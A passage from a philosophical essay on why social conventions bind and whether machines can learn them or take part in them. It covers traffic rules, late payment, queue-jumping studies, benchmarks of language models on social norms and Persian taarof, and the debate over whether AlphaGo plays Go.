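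People are also more forgiving of those who break a mere convention. In one of Verbeek's examples, a visitor to London asks someone for directions in English and finds that the person doesn't speak it. The visitor is surprised but not resentful. But people resent an unfaithful partner, or a driver who causes an accident by ignoring priority. Verbeek thinks few conventions remain mere conventions for long, because people come to rely on each other and feel wronged when others let them down.

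Reliance explains the duty to keep left very well. Oncoming drivers stake their lives on others keeping left, but on an empty road nobody is relying on the driver who swerves round a pothole. Reliance explains the duty to pay on time less well, because business customers pay late so often that a prudent supplier doesn't count on receiving the money by the due date. If reliance were the only source of the duty, a customer could weaken it by becoming known for paying late. Verbeek accepts a similar conclusion for extreme cases. If everyone knows that a norm is never in someone's interest, others will not rely on him to follow it, and it has no authority over him. The supplier can reply that she predicted payment on 20 June but was entitled to it on 31 May. That seems right, but her entitlement must then come from something other than her expectations.

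The duty to follow a conventional rule may come from fairness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit when others restrain themselves under shared rules owe them the same restraint. Suppose a firm buys £100,000 of goods a month and always pays 30 days late. It always holds about £100,000 that should be with its suppliers. If its own customers pay on time, the firm benefits from a practice that it does nothing to support. Fairness explains much less about why drivers should keep left, because keeping left is hardly a burden and a driver who strays to the right rarely gains anything.

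Robert Nozick objected to Hart's principle with a story about neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to entertain the street for a day. He argued that a resident who had enjoyed listening did not have to give up a day when his turn came, because the resident had never asked for the system. The objection has little force against a firm that asked for 30 days' credit.

Margaret Gilbert, whose example of the thank-you notes was a problem for Lewis's definition, has a third explanation. *Walking Together* starts from two people who go for a walk together. If one strides ahead, the other may rebuke him, which she could not do to a stranger who happened to be walking beside her. Gilbert holds that the two have a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone, and that a group's conventions are principles its members have jointly accepted. This fits payment well, since the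 supplier can release the firm from its debt but the firm can't release itself. It also explains why a supplier who expects lateness is still entitled to complain. But it fits driving badly, because a French motorist who has just left the ferry at Dover has made no commitment to British drivers, yet he has a duty to keep left as soon as he meets one.

In some cases, silence might supply the missing commitment. Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues, in *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, argue that conventions can create tacit agreements when people naturally interpret everyone's silence as confirming what the others expect. But silence does not always mean agreement. The owners of the Brimnes said nothing about late payments for months, and if the charterers took this as agreement to a later date, they were wrong.

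Reliance best explains the duty to keep left, while fairness and joint commitment explain more of the duty to pay on time, so there may be no single reason why conventions bind.

### Waiting for a funeral

In *Social Conventions* (2009), the legal philosopher Andrei Marmor argued that many conventions do not solve coordination problems. He counted a rule as a convention if a group's reason for following it would also have supported a different rule, had the group followed that one instead. The rules of chess meet this condition. But nobody needed to coordinate how to move bishops before chess existed, so the rules can't have solved that problem. They created the game, along with the kinds of skill and elegance that players value in it. Marmor also distinguished deep conventions, such as playing competitive board games, from the surface conventions through which people practise them, such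 as the rules of chess.

The Dutch rule against cutting across a funeral procession is a similar case. A driver who takes a gap between two of the cars insults the mourners only because the custom exists. A follower of Lewis could say that people need recognisable signals of respect, and that choosing a signal is a coordination problem. This explanation works if drivers already wanted to show respect to passing mourners and only lacked a way to do it, but it works less well if the custom gave them the idea of showing respect.

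Either way, a program that accounts only for delay and collision risk gives the car no reason to wait for the procession. The designer has to add the custom separately and may also want to record why it matters, so that the car can make an exception for an ambulance.

### What the designer has to supply

If conventions only specify deeper duties, a machine needs both the duties and the local facts. A car might be programmed with the duty not to endanger people and the information that local traffic keeps left. Like the motorist in Smit's example, it could then leave the left-hand side to avoid an oncoming car, whereas a car programmed only to keep left could not. But the duty is much harder to formalise than the local fact, just as the Dutch ban on causing danger was harder to formalise than the rule about priority from the right.

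Turiel's questions suggest that the distinction could also help decide who may change a rule. A shopkeeper should be able to tell a robot to serve customers in a different order, but not to shove them out of the way. A designer could label each rule by whether the owner may change it. Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that people would disagree about some of the labels, for instance in a robot that trains soldiers.

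If all of ethics is conventional, the designer has to set Harman's M by choosing the group whose agreement the machine will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality", a code that some society, group or individual actually has, from a normative sense, a code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. A machine that learns morality from surveys or records of behaviour learns it in the descriptive sense, and the result depends on whose answers or behaviour it uses.

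Suppose an agent has to learn when customers in a trade normally pay. The trade has 40 large firms, which each pay 20 invoices a month and take 60 days to pay each one, and 60 small firms, which each pay 5 invoices a month and take 30 days.

| What the agent counts | Paid after 30 days | Paid after 60 days | Normal time to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 30 days |
| Invoices | 300 of 1,100 | 800 of 1,100 | 60 days |

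On the same data, a customer who pays after 60 days is unusually late if each firm counts equally, but is behaving normally if each invoice counts equally. The designer could ask the people affected which way of counting to use, but she would first have to decide who is affected and whether a large firm gets more votes than a small one.

A conventionalist can reply that people don't choose their groups arbitrarily either, and that location usually determines whose practices apply. A car in London should follow the practices of people who use London's roads. This answer works well for cars, but it doesn't help an agent that handles a debt between firms in Hamburg and Manila.

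Kuipers counts morality and convention together as social norms, which encourage people to be trustworthy so that a society can gain from cooperation. He thinks bans on killing and the rule about driving on the right serve the same purpose, because both spare people the effort of protecting themselves from each other. He wants robots to earn trust according to the norms of "our society", but the designer must still decide who belongs to that society and what to do when its members disagree.

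Designers who believe in deeper duties also have to choose which duties to build in. They can at least hope to be right about what people owe each other, but if Harman is correct, there is nothing to be right about beyond what some group has agreed to.

### Unjust conventions

A convention can last for a long time without being fair. In the earlier model of the junction, going first was worth 2 and going second was worth 1. In a town where the driver of the more expensive car always goes first, someone in a cheap car gets 1 by waiting and 0 by challenging an expensive one, so she waits every time. If priority depended instead on who came from the right, and she was on the right half the time, she would average 1.5, but she can't change the convention alone. A self-driving car that learned from this town's traffic would learn to give way to more expensive cars.

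Harman tested his theory on a much worse injustice by imagining a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, but other parts of the moral agreement count against it. A myth that the slaves are less than human may hide the inconsistency. Once somebody exposes the myth, the owners ought to free their slaves under the agreement they already have. A conventionalist can therefore criticise a convention by appealing to other parts of the same agreement.

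In Harman's second society, nothing in the agreement counts against slavery. He thought such a society was unlikely, because treating people differently according to birth is arbitrary and people prefer their attitudes to be coherent. But if it existed, habit and self-interest might outweigh coherence, and the owners might have no reason to change until the slaves threatened to rebel. He held that outsiders could call this society unjust, but could not properly say that it was morally wrong of the owners to keep slaves.

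Harman's critics can reply that the slaves have a complaint against their owners whether or not they are strong enough to rebel. His best defence is that he was describing how moral judgments work, and that outsiders remain free to condemn the society and oppose it. This defence is less helpful for a machine, because a machine whose designer has chosen the owners as its reference group has no outside standard with which to condemn them.

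A machine with built-in duties could refuse to help the owners. But its makers would choose those duties, and they may have blind spots too, which a fixed list would preserve after everybody else had noticed them. Harman's first society suggests a partial remedy for either kind of machine. It could report cases where its rules conflict or rest on false beliefs, so that people can reconsider the rules.

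Theories of why conventions bind also give different results here. Under Hart's principle, people who carry the burdens of a practice without its benefits owe it nothing. Gilbert accepts that even a coerced agreement creates obligations, but she does not regard them as moral, and other reasons can outweigh them. Harman thought our moral agreement itself included the principle that forced agreements do not bind.

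### Visitors and clashing conventions

The motorist from the ferry is an easy case for every view. He wants to avoid killing anyone and knows that people in Britain keep left, so he has a reason to do the same without accepting anything else about British society.

Tipping is a harder case. A tourist from Tokyo, where people don't tip, eats in an American restaurant and leaves only the amount on the bill. American federal law lets employers pay waiters less than the usual minimum wage if tips make up the difference, so the waiter was relying on a tip. The tourist also paid a menu price that would probably have been higher without the custom. Reliance and fairness are therefore both reasons for him to tip. He can reply that he never agreed to the arrangement and that the restaurant should pay its own staff. This is a reasonable criticism of the custom, but the waiter loses money if the tourist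 acts on it. An AI agent that pays restaurant bills for tourists should therefore normally follow the custom of the restaurant's country and tell its user that it is doing so.

Sometimes one person belongs to two groups whose rules conflict. Harman mentions Antigone, who in Sophocles' play must either leave her brother unburied or disobey the king. Harman says that if she accepts both moralities, it can be true that she ought to bury him according to one and ought not to according to the other. She can't use his theory to decide which to follow. An opponent would say that at most one of these is her real duty, but she may find it just as hard to work out which.

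Clashes between payment conventions are often easier to resolve, because one action can satisfy both. If one party moves a Sunday deadline to Monday and the other moves it to the Friday before, an agent can make sure the money arrives by that Friday.

That is not possible when the same signal has two meanings. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction in a port town, where local drivers flash their headlights to let others go first but some visitors flash to show that they are coming through. With the payoffs used earlier for a crash, the car should go only if it is about 98 per cent certain that the other driver will wait. If these visitors give one flash in a hundred, the car can trust the signal. If they give one in ten, the chance that the other driver will wait is only 90 per cent, so the car should stay where it is until the other vehicle has clearly stopped.

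## Can a machine learn conventions from examples?

A newcomer to that port town would soon learn what a flash of headlights means there by watching other drivers and making a few mistakes, without anyone telling her the full rule. People learn most conventions this way. Perhaps a machine could too, in which case engineers would not have to write them down.

Learning from examples has become a more plausible reply to the formalisation problem since language models began learning from huge amounts of text by people who follow conventions. But a learner has to handle exceptions that nobody has mentioned to it, as well as remember old examples. People are good at this, and psychologists have used the rule against jumping a queue to study how they do it.

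### When people accept queue-jumping

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, described 25 reasons for going to the front of a line and asked people whether each was acceptable. They kept the answers of 301 participants, each of whom read about a deli (12 reasons), a bathroom (7) or an airport security check (6). These are some of the deli cases, with two features that the researchers recorded:

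| The person at the deli | Wants to buy something now | Has already waited once |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped his soup spoon and needs another | No | Yes |
| Wants a refill of tap water | No | Yes |
| Wants to buy another soda | Yes | Yes |
| Has questions about a catering order for next week | No | No |
| Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | Yes | No |
| Wants a sandwich | Yes | No |

A programmer might guess that people may skip the line unless they want to buy something now. Under that rule, the diabetic would have to wait while the customer with the catering questions went ahead. The participants' answers did not fit this rule. Participants also disagreed with each other about many of the cases, which Awad and colleagues took as a sign that people were not applying any simple rule. Disagreement alone does not show this, because if 60 per cent of people follow one simple rule and 40 per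 cent follow another, they will divide 60 to 40 wherever the two rules differ. Whatever the explanation, a robot cashier must either serve the customer with the spoon or send him to the back, even when people disagree about which is right.

Participants also estimated how the queue-jumper would affect himself and the people in line, and what would happen if everyone in his situation did the same. This last question tests what philosophers call universalisation, and the answers to it correlated more strongly with the verdicts than the other estimates did. For example, there would be no line left if everyone who wanted a sandwich could go to the front, but the people waiting would hardly notice if only those who had dropped a spoon could do so.

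The queue-jumper's own gain had no detectable effect on the verdicts. But participants' estimates of this gain hardly varied with the reason for jumping the queue, so the question about gain probably failed to measure need, which is what makes the diabetic's case so easy.

Universalisation does not explain every case. Awad and colleagues suggest that a customer who wants a soda should probably wait, even if serving him takes no longer than pouring a glass of tap water. If equally many people want each drink, letting all the soda customers go to the front would delay the line as much as letting all the water customers do so. The difference seems to lie in the purpose of the line, which is to decide who buys first. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which used queue-jumping cases with 403 participants to test early language models, divided this purpose into parts, including whether the person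 wants the main service and whether he has already waited and received what he waited for. A person whose apple turned out to be rotten, for example, has waited but has not received a proper apple.

Deciding what "everyone in his situation" means is also difficult. The customer with the spoon belongs to the group of people who have dropped their spoons, but also to the much larger group who want something quick. Universalising gives different answers for the two groups. Lewis noticed the same problem with precedents, which people can extend in many ways but usually extend in the same way. A machine that universalises has to pick the description that people would pick.

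### What if everyone left the line?

*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people universalise without being prompted. Participants watched videos of a simple game in which eight figures queue to collect water. In each of 39 maps, one figure leaves the line and heads straight for the water. Forty-nine people judged how acceptable this was, and another 50 estimated what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

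The researchers also wrote a program to simulate everyone leaving the line. Each figure takes the shortest route to the water, treating the others as obstacles and replanning at every step. The program compares the total time with that of an orderly line.

An example shows why this can differ from the effect of one person's act. Eight people queue for a tap, and each takes a minute to fill a bucket. They finish after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 minutes, so their times add up to 36 minutes.

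- If the last person goes to the front, the total is still 36, but seven people each lose a place.
- If all eight rush at the tap and the jostling makes each turn last a minute and a half, the total rises to 54.
- If there is a second tap that nobody is using, and half of them go to each, the total falls to 20.

A single queue-jumper does no harm if only total time counts. Universalising means asking what would happen if everyone left the line, which would be a disaster when there is one tap but is what everyone should do when there are two. One of the real maps had a single well at the end of a narrow path. A figure who sneaked onto the path slightly reduced the total time, but participants judged the act wrong.

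Kwon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the average judgements, using universalisation and four measures of the actual outcome: total time, places lost, extra time for those delayed, and inequality. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the judgements, so it accounted for about 79 per cent of their variation. Removing universalisation reduced this to 70 per cent, and removing places lost instead reduced it to 69 per cent. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy slightly, because the researchers tested it on the same 39 maps they had fitted it to.

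No participant condemned every departure from the line, so nobody treated the rule as absolute. Universalisation helped to predict the judgements of 64 per cent of participants, and total time helped to predict those of 51 per cent. So people who agree about one case may have judged it in different ways, and may disagree about the next. *How universal is universalization?* notes that the evidence comes only from English-speaking residents of the United States.

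### A network that people can read

In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, the journal version of the deli study, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) turned their results into a program. They took an existing way of recording preferences that depend on circumstances, such as preferring red wine if there is meat, and added variables for the situation and its estimated effects. The resulting network has two routes to a verdict. On the slow route, the reason for jumping the queue determines the estimated effects, which determine the verdict. On the fast route, the place determines the verdict directly. The data supported a fast route for the airport, where people's verdicts differed from those at the deli and the bathroom.

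Awad and colleagues then tested how well the network could predict a person's verdict from the place, the reason and that person's own estimates of the effects. They report that it outperformed most standard machine-learning methods. This is encouraging because anyone can inspect the network and see which variables influence which.

But the test left out the hardest part of the task, which is estimating the effects of an exception. People had already done this, so the program did not have to work out that dealing with a missing spoon takes five seconds and a catering order ten minutes. And if the researchers divided the answers at random into training and test sets, the same 25 reasons appeared in both, so the network never faced a new one. Awad and colleagues warn that a system that learns from examples will go wrong when an exception is very unlike anything in its training. They propose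 modelling how people evaluate exceptions, as well as which ones they accept. A program could do this evaluation in the water game because the whole world was a grid with eight figures. A program for a real deli would need to know a lot about soup, diabetes and ovens, and language models are the most obvious source of such knowledge.

### Predicting the average American

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated how appropriate 50 of these scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked four language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and averaged five answers from each model. They then compared each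 model's typical error with the typical distance between one participant's ratings and the group averages.

The participants could answer only in whole numbers, whereas the models could use decimals. The fairer comparison therefore rounds the models' estimates.

| Model | Average error, rounded | People it outperformed | Average error, with decimals | People it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
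| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% | 0.87 | 98.0% |

These results are strong evidence that unwritten norms leave traces in writing. The models' estimates accounted for between 82 and 91 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, even though the models had no direct experience of situations such as riding a bus.

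The comparison with individuals is less impressive than it sounds, because the models estimated an average while the participants gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues reply that a judgement of appropriateness is itself an estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but a single opinion is still a poor guide to an average. The study's typical standard error of 0.32, with about 40 ratings per scenario, implies that ratings of a scenario typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The average of five participants' answers would then typically miss the group average by about 0.7. GPT-4.5 was therefore roughly as accurate as a poll of five people, which is still useful to an engineer who can't take a poll in every situation.

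Some individual errors were large. GPT-4.5 estimated 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7. Three of the four models rated reading in church much too low, perhaps because the participants were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four rated mumbling at the cinema less acceptable than people did, and kissing there more acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film, and that novels and films show more kissing in cinemas than real audiences would like. These explanations are guesses. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so a designer who takes the majority answer from several models will catch fewer mistakes than if the models' errors were independent.

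### A taxi driver who refuses the fare

At the end of a ride in Iran, the driver may tell the passenger to be his guest this time. An Iranian would recognise the offer as taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people say things they don't literally mean, and would insist on paying. A foreigner might thank the driver and get out. A payment program could easily make the same mistake, because in Singh's logic of commitments a creditor can release a debtor, and the driver's words look exactly like a release.

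Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested five language models on 450 role-play scenarios. Taarof was expected in about 70 per cent of them and out of place in the rest. For example, an employee whose boss offers him coffee should decline at first. But a chief executive should accept when an employee brings a traditional tea from her own culture to a meeting, since refusing could seem disrespectful. Another model, GPT-4, checked each reply against a brief description of the behaviour expected in that scenario. It agreed with human checkers on 94 per cent of a sample of 50 replies. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups.

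| Who replied | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

So the models did about as well as people who knew little about Iran. Ordinary politeness was not enough to meet Persian expectations. A standard classifier rated 84.5 per cent of the replies from one model, Llama 3, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met those expectations.

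The models did much better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, and GPT-4o rose by 33 points. The situations were the same, so these models must already have learned much of what they needed but did not use it when prompted in English.

With 12 examples in the prompt, a small version of Llama 3 improved from 37.2 to 57.6 per cent on the test scenarios where taarof was expected. The researchers then trained it on pairs of good and bad replies to make it more likely to produce the good ones. It reached 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' score, and also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. The test was small, but the number of correct replies rose from 29 to 62 out of 78. A possible weakness is that GPT-4 both helped to write the training examples and marked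 the answers.

Taarof seems to be an example of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which people can acquire only by living in a society. Iranians learn it through years of practice and correction, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues think it is particularly hard to encode as explicit rules. Yet a few hundred examples brought a small model close to native level on their test. The test covers only single replies, while real taarof can continue for several rounds. If a driver refuses the fare a third time, for example, the passenger has to decide whether the refusal is now sincere.

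### Choosing what to do in a video

Both of those tests describe the situation in words, and whoever wrote the description has already picked out some of what matters. A robot has to recognise the situation for itself. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions based on short first-person videos of everyday life. A model has to choose the best of five actions and the best of five reasons. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in mud. The best response is to get to dry ground first and help from there, which respects both safety and the duty to help.

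People got both right 92.4 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7 per cent, and always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3. The researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to faulty judgements about norms, and fewer than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. If they are right, better perception would not have helped much. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

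The human score is high partly because the researchers kept only questions with an answer that most people accept. Two people checked each question, the researchers settled disagreements, and they rejected 58 per cent of the material they had first sampled. The models also saw only one frame per second, combined into a single picture, which would hide much of the timing that drivers use to communicate. However, giving the models similar solved examples to consult improved their scores by about 10 per cent.

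### What the scores leave open

The models in these studies date from 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about what models can do in October 2026. Even a perfect score would leave open some questions about what the tests measure.

An average can hide local differences. Suppose people in one town rate chatting to strangers on the bus at 9, people in another rate it at 5, and a survey includes equal numbers from each. A model that predicts 7 will score perfectly, although it is wrong in both towns. Strimling and colleagues used only American participants and acknowledge that the models might do worse for other societies. Even within America, their average combines bars, churches and buses from Alaska to Florida. A driver who had learned only the national average for left turns would not expect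 Pittsburgh's custom of letting the first left-turning car go before oncoming traffic.

People also describe norms differently from how they practise them. Most Californians would probably say in a survey that drivers should stop at a stop sign, and standard invoices request payment in 30 days even from customers who always take 60. A model trained on text learns mostly from what people say about their conduct, while one trained on recordings learns what they do, including the illegal habits that some self-driving cars have copied. The expectations in the taarof benchmark came from academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed them. The native speakers in the experiment still departed from those expectations in nearly one case in five. They may have made mistakes, or the references may describe stricter manners than people now observe.

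Practice also changes after training ends. Many texts treat an American postmark as showing when somebody posted a letter, and the Postal Service's recent warning against relying on this is a tiny part of the writing on postmarks. A model that follows the bulk of its training text may tell a taxpayer that posting a cheque on the last day is safe. Engineers can give the model recent documents to consult, which works well when somebody has announced the change, but not for changes that nobody announces, such as drivers no longer letting each other in at a junction.

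A model can judge a convention correctly and still act wrongly. Strimling and colleagues tested only predictions, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested only replies, so neither study shows whether a model acts in line with its own ratings. The effect of the Persian prompts suggests that it may not. A tourist's payment agent might explain taarof correctly when asked in Persian, then accept the free ride because the tourist gave it instructions in English.

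### Is a trained model a formalisation?

A trained model is a program that derives verdicts from descriptions of the facts, as a formalised rule does. It is less clear whether the model also counts as a statement of a rule, because it consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can find a rule such as "insist on paying the driver" by reading them.

People usually want a formalisation so that they can read it, check it and argue about it. A trained model does not let them do any of this directly, so it seems better to say that it computes the verdicts of a convention without formalising it. If anything that lets a computer reach those verdicts counted as stating the rule, a trained model would be a formalisation, and conventions would be much easier to formalise than sceptics have claimed.

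On this reading, the results count against one version of the claim that formalisation is impossible, but not against McDowell's. The trained Llama model is evidence, at least for single replies, against the claim that no program could give the judgements that people give. McDowell's claim is that nobody could reduce those judgements to a code and apply it mechanically. He could accept every score in these studies and add that they show how much the models learned without a code.

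Learning also does not remove the need to write rules down. To test and train models, Gohari Sadr and colleagues collected 30 types of taarof and attached an expectation to every scenario, such as insisting on paying a bill even after a refusal. Each expectation is a small written rule. It is much easier to write than a full theory of taarof, because it covers a single situation and a human or a model can interpret it sensibly. But somebody still had to decide the right behaviour in each original scenario before GPT-4 generated variations with the same expected behaviour.

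Almost no one can read the inner workings of a trained model. The same is true of a pocket calculator's circuits, but this rarely matters because its makers can check its answers against arithmetic. Testers can check a model's judgements about queue-jumping only against what people say, and people disagree about many cases. Testers therefore depend on a sample of situations and a sample of people, and they can't tell from a good result how the model will treat a situation outside the sample.

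The taarof study shows what can go wrong. GPT-4o met expectations in 43.6 per cent of scenarios when the user was a woman, but only 30.9 per cent when the user was a man, although the expected behaviour was the same. Some of its replies declined a woman's offer to pay for dinner on the ground that men should pay. Those replies did the right thing for the wrong reason, one that does not apply when a man makes the same offer. If a written rule had mentioned the user's sex, anyone reading it would have noticed at once. The researchers found the problem only because they suspected it and wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the user's sex. They could not have checked everything this way, because a single scenario with 20 yes-or-no features that might matter has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions.

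Trained models are also harder to correct than written rules. An engineer can delete an unwanted condition from a rule, but with a trained model she has to provide new examples and then test whether the change has affected anything else. If a robot cashier sends a customer to the back of the line, the customer may also want to know why. With the network that Awad and colleagues built, the estimated delay could serve as the explanation. A language model could produce a fluent explanation, but it might have given the same verdict for some other reason.

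People's grasp of conventions is no easier to inspect than a machine's. An Iranian host can't recite the rules of taarof, just as Harman's acrobats and musicians can't state their understanding, yet nobody refuses to dine with her for that reason. Her guests have other grounds for trusting her. She learned her manners among the same people who now judge them, and they correct her when she slips. Other hosts also don't automatically repeat her mistakes, whereas if a million travellers use the same payment agent, one misunderstanding about taxi drivers can leave a million fares unpaid.

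Designers can recover some of what is lost by keeping the learned part small. A payment agent in Tehran could use a trained model only to estimate the probability q that a driver's offer of a free ride is a ritual, and a written rule could then decide what to do. Suppose the designer assigns a penalty of 10 to leaving without paying a driver who expected his fare, and a penalty of 1 to insisting on paying a driver who meant the offer. Accepting the ride has an expected penalty of 10q and insisting has an expected penalty of 1 − q, so the agent should insist whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The estimate of q remains as unreadable as before, but anyone who thinks the agent insists too much or too little can see the two penalties and change them.

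## Can a machine take part in a convention, or only copy it?

The payment agent in Tehran can estimate how likely a driver's offer is to be a ritual without taking part in the ritual. Similarly, a traffic researcher watching a junction from a café window can learn to predict who will go first, but she joins the drivers' convention only when she drives. Language models' scores on tests of norms measure prediction, so they don't show whether a machine could ever take part in a convention as drivers do.

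### What a participant expects

On Lewis's account, a party to a convention expects the others to conform, and they expect the same of him. A self-driving car in Britain can easily conform to the rule of keeping left, and other drivers can expect it to do so without having any opinion about what goes on inside it. To choose a side of the road, an oncoming driver needs to know only how likely the car is to keep left, which he can estimate from its record of reliable behaviour.

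Reliable behaviour is not enough to make something a party to a convention. Drivers rely completely on a tram to stay on its rails, but it would do so whatever they did. A car with a fixed instruction to keep left is like the tram. Suppose instead that the car's software estimates the share of drivers who keep left, assigns a heavy penalty to collisions, and chooses the side with the lower expected penalty. This car keeps left because the others do. Whether to call its estimate an expectation is partly a matter of words, but it does the same job as a driver's expectation. It rests on evidence about other drivers, and if they changed sides, the car would too.

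Even so, this car would have been dangerous in Sweden on the morning of 3 September 1967. Traffic stopped shortly before five o'clock, moved from the left side of the road to the right, and set off again at five. If the car based its estimate on the last 100 vehicles it had met, it would have kept left until more than 50 of them had been driving on the right. Swedish drivers changed together because they had all heard the same announcement and knew that the others had too. That morning they needed something close to Lewis's common-knowledge condition, which his critics find too demanding. A machine could have changed sides with them if it had treated the announcement as evidence about what others would do.

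People usually keep left without thinking about what others are thinking. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) still distinguishes a habit from a social practice. From outside, a practice can look like several people performing their habits at the same time, but the participants know that they are acting as part of it and watch whether the others comply. A self-driving car constantly watches other road users, but mainly to predict where they will go. It has no interest in whether they are doing their part, which some philosophers think it would need in order to follow a rule.

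### Does AlphaGo play Go?

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) sets out an argument, taken from Wittgenstein, that it did not play Go at all. Wittgenstein imagined a god who creates an exact copy of part of England in a wilderness, where it exists for two minutes. One inhabitant does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. As Lyre reads him, Wittgenstein thought that this man is not calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics around him. Games need a practice too, since without one nobody can check the moves. AlphaGo does not take part in the public practice of Go, so on this view it only places stones correctly.

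AlphaGo, however, played a human champion in public, not in the wilderness, and experts judged its moves. They found the 37th move of the second game spectacular because it went against very old advice. If AlphaGo had tried to place a stone illegally, somebody would have objected. The match therefore took place within a practice, and the sceptic has to explain what was missing from AlphaGo's relation to it.

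Lyre also gives a functional reply. A chess piece is a knight because of the role the rules give it, and a program can learn that role. Translation programs also have what he calls indirect social grounding, because they learn from texts by people who take part in social practices. He treats grounding as a matter of degree and thinks a future system could become a real part of the language community. By the same reasoning, the first AlphaGo should have had some indirect grounding, since it began by learning from millions of human moves, but Lyre does not grant it any. AlphaGo Zero is a better example for the sceptic, because it started from the rules and learned only by playing against itself. It beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none, so any lack of grounding did not make it a weaker player.

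Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no amount of correct output would show that a machine follows a rule. A machine can produce results that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate one's performance, correct it and ask for reasons. He says that when people use language models, only the people judge what is correct and answer for the consequences. A model's output can be wrong, but the model has not broken a commitment.

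Suppose an automated payment agent tells a supplier that £1,000 will arrive by Friday, and the money doesn't arrive. The supplier will complain to the firm, as she would if a human bookkeeper had made the promise. But she could also reproach the bookkeeper, who might feel ashamed or lose his job. Reproaching the agent would be pointless unless it led somebody to reprogram it.

Machines are open to correction in a weaker sense. The American road safety regulator got Tesla to remove its rolling stop feature, and researchers improved a small language model's Persian manners with a few hundred examples. Fenoglio's test also requires a participant to have a standing among others, and he holds that no evidence about a machine's behaviour could show that it has this standing. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it to artificial systems.

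This makes the argument safe from counterexamples but limits what it can establish. If no behaviour would reveal the difference, the argument gives no reason to expect that a machine will misjudge whose turn it is at a junction or when a bill is due. The argument matters more for deciding whom to blame after a mistake. In California, police send notices of noncompliance to the manufacturer of a driverless car, which is consistent with Fenoglio's view that people remain accountable.

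### Standing behind a judgement

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam installs an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who takes a garage's advice about his engine. Brian and Charles are being sensible, but Adam hardly seems to have thought at all.

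Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam chooses wrongly, the remorse will be his, whatever the app advised. Moral advice also depends on who gives it, since the same sentence can be profound from someone whose life shows that she understands it and banal on a tea towel. A machine has not lived such a life, and it lacks the face and body through which people recognise sincerity, so it cannot vouch for what it says. Sparrow adds that a machine's choices are not decisions for the machine, because nobody can make sense of the idea that guilt might ruin its life. He struggles to imagine this ever changing.

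Adam would have been just as shallow if he had left the decision to a panel of human experts and slept well, so the story shows more about him than about the app. Sparrow could accept this, since he thinks nobody can hand over responsibility for a moral choice. His argument about authority does not depend on the story, but it applies to some conventions much more than to others. A motorist who leaves the ferry at Dover and asks which side to drive on has a problem like Brian's. A road sign, a police officer or an app will serve him equally well if the answer is right.

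When a car only copies the rule of keeping left, oncoming drivers lose nothing. Conventions that express something are different. If an empty driverless car waits for a funeral procession to pass, it does not insult the mourners, but it is hard to say who has shown them respect. The company that runs the car might claim to have done so, as a shop might when it lowers its flag. But a machine that only copies the behaviour may leave out the part that the mourners care about.

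### Pedestrians who step out

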